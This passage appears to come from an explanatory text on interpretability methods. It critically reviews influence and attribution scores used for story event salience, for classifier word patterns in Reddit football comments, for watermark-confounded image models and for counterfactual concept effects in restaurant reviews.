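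A score that predicts only the size of a feature's effect can still help someone choose which features to examine. Deciding whether to raise or lower a feature requires testing the direction of its effect, which is feasible once the list is short. For example, steering 20 features both ways on 100 prompts takes 4,000 runs, plus 100 without steering for comparison.

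## Conclusions about texts and concepts

Some researchers use influence scores to study texts, with the language model as a measuring instrument. A literary scholar might want to know which events hold a story together, and a social scientist might want to know how fans talk when their team is losing. Because the scores describe the model, conclusions about the story or the fans need further evidence.

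### Deleting a sentence from a story

In 1966 the critic Roland Barthes distinguished the events that a plot needs, which he called cardinal functions, from those that fill the gaps between them. Removing a cardinal function breaks the story's chain of causes. Otake, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Event Salience in Narratives via Barthes' Cardinal Functions*, turned this idea into a calculation. They delete a sentence Sₖ and measure how much less likely the rest of the story becomes according to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

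salience(Sₖ) = [log p(later sentences | earlier sentences, Sₖ) − log p(later sentences | earlier sentences)] / number of tokens in the later sentences

Salience here means importance to the plot. The formula is leave-one-out, but the score measures how much a sentence helps GPT-2 predict text that someone else wrote rather than its own output.

They illustrate the method with a six-sentence *Cinderella*, slightly shortened here:

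| Sentence | Important event? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cinderella draws water from a well. | No | 0.193 |
| A fairy godmother provides clothes, a carriage and a coachman. | Yes | 0.309 |
| Cinderella goes to the ball. | Yes | 0.214 |
| Cinderella greets her stepsisters, but they do not notice. | No | −0.014 |
| The prince falls in love with Cinderella. | Yes | 0.394 |
| Cinderella marries the prince. | Yes | −0.112 |

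The prince's love scores highest, as it should. The marriage scores lowest because nothing follows it except a marker for the end of the text, so the method is unreliable for endings. Drawing water scores almost as high as going to the ball, perhaps because the sentence about it comes first and introduces Cinderella by name. A sentence can help a model predict what follows without being important to the plot.

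Before trying the method on real stories, the researchers checked whether deleting a sentence affects GPT-2's predictions. They used about 98,000 five-sentence stories from ROCStories, a collection written to capture causal links between everyday events. Deleting a sentence lowered the probability GPT-2 assigned to the rest of the story 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because the check assumes that every sentence in these stories is important, a measure that fell whenever any sentence was deleted would also pass. The check therefore can't show that the method distinguishes important sentences from unimportant ones.

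#### From folktales to novels

The main test used 15 Russian folktales in which an annotator had labelled 170 important events. Otake and colleagues ranked the sentences of each tale by salience and computed mean average precision, which is higher when the labelled sentences are near the top and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking. Deletion scored 0.261, or 0.280 after they trained GPT-2 further on the unlabelled text of the same folktales. Ranking later sentences higher scored 0.277, and TF-IDF, which adds up how distinctive a sentence's words are, scored 0.279. Combining deletion with TF-IDF raised the best score to 0.301, but the improvement over TF-IDF alone was not significant (p = 0.21). A test with only 15 stories could easily miss a real difference, but these results give little reason to prefer deletion to TF-IDF.

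In *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories*, Wilmot and Keller (2021) extended the method to novels and plays, where an early event may matter hundreds of pages later. They gave a language model a searchable memory of earlier passages and a store of plot summaries. Even so, they measured each deletion's effect on only about the next 128 tokens, because scoring the rest of a novel after every deletion would take too long.

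Nobody had labelled the important sentences in whole novels, so a program made proxy labels from study guides. It compared each sentence of a chapter summary with sentences at a similar point in the chapter and marked up to three close matches as important. This produced about 215,000 labels for 226 works. The table shows mean average precision for these works and for the folktales.

| Ranking | Folktales | Novels and plays |
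|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.213 | 0.178 |
| Better of two rules based on position | 0.277 | 0.207 |
| Clustering of similar sentences | 0.275 | 0.230 |
| Deletion without memory or stored plots | 0.280 | 0.246 |
| Deletion with both | 0.319 | 0.294 |
| Deletion with both, measured by the change in embeddings | 0.319 | 0.312 |

(The folktale score for deletion without memory is the best from GPT-2. The better position rule favours later sentences in folktales and earlier ones in novels.)

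Deletion has a clearer advantage here than in the folktales. The proxy labels mark sentences that an embedding model rates as similar to the summary, which could favour measures based on similarity. But the clustering baseline used the same embedding model and still did worse than deletion. The labels also draw on the whole book, so a false lead that briefly changes the direction of the plot counts as unimportant. Wilmot and Keller point out that their measure may flag such leads because it uses only a short stretch of the text that follows.

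#### Summarising compared with deleting

In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) collected labels directly from readers. Five crowdworkers each chose the most important sentence in each of 500 ROCStories, and the researchers ranked the sentences by votes. They then trained a model to give similar embeddings to "narrative twins", which tell the same plot in different words, and different embeddings to a story with similar wording but a changed main event.

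They used these embeddings to compare four ideas of importance:

- Deletion: how much the story's embedding changes without the sentence.
- Shifting: how much it changes when the sentence moves elsewhere.
- Disruption: how much the sentence changes the embedding of the story so far.
- Summarisation: how similar the sentence's own embedding is to that of the whole story.

They also tested the measures on longer Wikipedia plot summaries with labelled turning points. The table shows rank correlation with readers' votes for the short stories and AUROC for the plot summaries.

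| Ranking | Short stories, correlation | Wikipedia plots, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Later sentences higher | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Disruption | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Shifting | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Summarisation | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to score each sentence | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| A second group of five readers | 0.50 | not measured |

Summarisation did best among the four, although it removes nothing and doesn't measure influence. Asking a large language model directly did better still. Someone who only wants to find a story's main events therefore has little reason to use deletion, unless the text is too long for the large model to process well.

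The training also relied on a language model, which the researchers used to identify the main event in each story before changing it. They acknowledge that this is a weak form of supervision. Summarisation's lead over deletion on the short stories also depended on the training, because it disappeared (0.35 against 0.37) when they replaced the retellings with two slightly different embeddings of the same text.

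#### What agreement with readers validates

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement can't show whether a score is faithful to a model. But when the conclusion is about what readers find important, their judgement is the right standard. Agreement with it shows that a score ranks sentences roughly as those readers do, for that kind of story and that question. Readers who choose the most important sentence, study-guide writers who summarise a chapter and folklorists who label plot functions may each have a different idea of importance.

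Agreement between scores and readers' votes doesn't show why a sentence is important, because the scores could reflect its position or distinctive words. It also leaves Barthes's claim about deletion largely untested, because none of these readers saw a story with a sentence missing. A more direct test would give some readers the full story and others a version without one event, then ask both groups whether the later events make sense. If readers were most confused when the missing sentences had high deletion scores, the scores would be measuring something close to what Barthes described.

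### Reading patterns off a classifier

Influence scores can also suggest patterns in a large collection of texts. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, studied 23,801 comments that American football fans posted on Reddit during games. They wanted to know how winning and losing affect what fans write:

1. Match each comment to the team's estimated chance of winning when the fan posted it.
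2. Train a classifier to predict that chance from the comment.
3. Score each word's influence on the prediction, using leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME.
4. Take each word's median score across comments, and drop words that appear fewer than 10 or 100 times.

The game affects the comments, not the other way around, so the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. The researchers argue that the scores can still be read from cause to effect. A classifier learns associations, which have no direction, and we can use common sense to infer the direction.

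Words such as "terrible" and "worst" pointed towards losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" pointed towards winning. The researchers conclude that fans describe the action when their team is ahead and make harsher, more subjective comments when it is behind. "Announcers" and "commentators" also pointed towards winning, which the researchers attribute to fans defending a successful team against criticism.

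The last interpretation shows how easy it is to explain a word's association after the fact. If "announcers" had been associated with losing, one could have said that frustrated fans blame the commentary. The main support for the findings is that they match known or expected behaviour. This gives some support to the result for "terrible", but much less to the surprising patterns that would make the method useful.

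The classifier may also be weak. Its mean squared error was 0.074, so its predictions were typically off by about 27 percentage points. If the true chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.083. The researchers don't report the error of a constant guess on their data, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier learned from the words.

#### Reversing the direction changes the size

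Even with a perfect classifier, a score for predicting the game from a word isn't the effect of the game on the use of that word. Suppose half the comments come from fans whose team is winning, and the classifier looks at one word at a time:

| Word | Winning comments that use it | Losing comments that use it | Chance of winning, with and without the word | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
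| A | 3% | 1% | 0.75 and 0.49 | 0.26 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.75 and 0.44 | 0.31 |

The scores are similar, but the use of word B is 20 percentage points higher in winning comments than in losing ones, while the use of word A is only 2 points higher. Counting the words in winning and losing comments would measure this directly. The counts would also be a good control for the whole method, which is worthwhile only if it finds patterns that the counts miss. Another control would be to shuffle the chances of winning among the comments, retrain the classifier and check which words still get high scores. Those words may get high scores whatever the classifier is predicting.

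### Conspicuous features and informative ones

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that scores can highlight whatever stands out in an input, whether or not it is informative. They use "salience" to mean conspicuous features, such as sharp edges and bright areas, not attribution plots. All their evidence comes from images.

They trained models to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. In the "confounded" set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats, so it helped to identify dogs. In the "balanced" set it appeared on half of each, and in a third set it never appeared. The models trained on the confounded set used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 on balanced ones.

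If the scores showed what the models had learned, the watermark should have scored higher in the confounded models than in the balanced ones. The researchers tested five scoring methods, including integrated gradients. When a test picture had a watermark, that area received about twice the average importance, whichever set the model had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while the choice of confounded or balanced training set explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The highest scores came from models that had never seen a watermark in training, and a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps.

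A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave brighter pictures higher scores for lightness, again largely regardless of what the model had learned.

A high score in the balanced set isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a model can depend on a feature that doesn't distinguish the classes. For example, it might use the watermark's pattern to subtract the watermark from the image of the animal, even though the watermark is unrelated to the species. In corpus analysis, researchers therefore can't infer from a high score that a feature distinguishes the classes.

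How far this applies to text is unclear. All five methods pass gradients or relevance back through the network, and some multiply the result by the pixel's value, which helps to explain the effect of brightness. Words have no brightness, and Kaeberlein and Alikanhi used methods that remove words instead. But text may have its own conspicuous features, such as capital letters, insults or the first word of a comment. A similar experiment could train one classifier with "BREAKING" added to 80 per cent of winning comments and 20 per cent of losing ones, and another with it added to half of each, then check whether a method's scores distinguish the two classifiers.

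### Changing one concept in a review

Researchers often want to measure the effect of a concept, such as whether a review praises the service. Deleting words one at a time does this poorly because many different words can express the same concept. Fluent replacements, used earlier to test scores for words, can change the whole concept at once.

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect of a concept on one prediction. Take a review x in which concept C has the value c, and let x′ be the review the same diner would have written about the same visit if C had the value c′ and nothing else had changed. With f as the classifier's output, the individual causal concept effect is

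effect = average of f(x′) − f(x)

The average is needed because the diner could have expressed the change in many ways. In practice, the researchers use one edited review as x′.

Paid crowdworkers made these edits. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", which changes the service from negative to positive. The dataset grew from 2,299 restaurant reviews to 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise. Five people labelled each aspect of each text, and the majority label matched the requested change for 99 per cent of the edits.

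#### Measuring the error of an explanation

An explanation method takes the original review and predicts how an edit would change the classifier's output. The error is the distance between the predicted and measured changes, averaged over many pairs of reviews. Three distances are used, and they can give conflicting results. For example, if a classifier chooses between a low and a high rating and an edit moves its probabilities from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.2), the measured change is (0.5, −0.5).

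| Predicted effect | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance (direction only) | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

The first prediction has the right direction but is too small. The second has the right size but the wrong direction.

Abraham and colleagues tested six methods on a classifier built from BERT. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Only two methods matched the baseline on any of the three distances. One removes information about a concept from the model's internal representation, and the other fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the aspects.

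The comparison isn't entirely even. The baseline was given the change to make and used another model's predictions of the aspects, while several of the methods weren't given information on whether the service was becoming better or worse. But someone using those methods would also lack this information. The baseline also queries the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise.

#### Counterfactuals written by a model

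Human edits are expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had language models write them. They prompted the models to change one aspect of a review and keep the others the same, then compared the resulting effects with those of CEBaB's human edits for five sentiment models. The errors below are averages over the three distances, using either one or ten substitute reviews for each original.

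| Source of the substitute review | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small T5 model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review chosen by a trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same aspects (the earlier baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

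Writing a new version of a review roughly halved the error of the earlier baseline. An edit can keep most of the original, whereas a matched review comes from another diner, who may have visited a different restaurant and written in a different style. T5 was trained on CEBaB's human edits, but ChatGPT did nearly as well with only three examples. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, so it may still suit a very large collection.

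Gat and colleagues also proved that comparing accurate counterfactuals ranks the average effects of two concepts correctly, while a method based only on observed associations can get the order wrong because of a hidden common cause. This guarantee depends on the quality of the edits. If a model asked to improve how a review describes the service also makes the whole review more cheerful, part of the measured effect comes from the tone. Checking a sample of edits by hand would catch the obvious cases. They also built a second benchmark, about people's stances on issues such as abortion, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference edits. The results were similar, but references written by one language model may favour edits written by another.

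### The model, the data and the world

A good edit establishes that a classifier depends on a concept. Two other conclusions sound similar but need different evidence:

| Conclusion | Example | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model depends on X | The predicted rating rises when only the service in a review improves | Edits that change X alone, on texts like those the conclusion covers |
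| X predicts the label in the data | Reviews that praise the service have higher ratings | Counts or predictions that hold in new texts, with the other aspects held constant if the claim is that service adds information |
| X causes the outcome in the world | Better service makes diners rate a restaurant higher | An experiment, or observations with good reasons to rule out other causes and reverse causation |

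*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws related distinctions for research on models' internal components. Observations support claims about associations, while interventions such as ablation support claims about a change's average effect over a set of prompts. Claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt under an untried change are mostly impossible to verify without controlled data. CEBaB supplies some of those data for classifiers, since anyone can run the model on both versions of a review.

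A model may not use X even if X predicts the label. If reviewers who praise the waiter nearly always mention leaving a large tip, a classifier could rely on the mention of the tip alone. A single edit can also fail to reveal a dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that counterfactual tests overlook causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, as with two passages that state the same date.

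The effects on a model and on people can also differ in size. CEBaB includes crowdworkers' star ratings of the edited reviews, so Abraham and colleagues could measure both. These are the average changes when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
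| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The researchers conclude that the model has captured the real effects, and it does put the four aspects in the right order. But its estimate of how much service matters to these readers would be about 45 per cent too high. The error comes from the model, because the edits correctly measure how much the model depends on service.

The crowdworkers judged how positive edited reviews were, so even these human ratings show how changes to the text affect readers' judgments, not how service affects diners. To measure the effect of service, a restaurant chain could add waiters on randomly chosen evenings and compare diners' ratings with those from other evenings.

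*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub for causality in healthcare AI, makes the general point that an explanation of a model applies to the world only as far as the model has learned something true about the world. A model can be very accurate without learning much about the world, because its training data are full of correlations it can use.

For the football comments, the order of events rules out reverse causation but not other causes. Fans of a strong team may have their own slang, and people may write differently late in a close game, whichever team is ahead. A better test of the effect of winning would compare comments from the same team's fans in the few minutes before and after a sudden score. If mentions of the announcers rose after the team scored and fell after its opponent did, in games not used to find the pattern, the evidence for the claim would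 come from the fans' behaviour rather than from the classifier.
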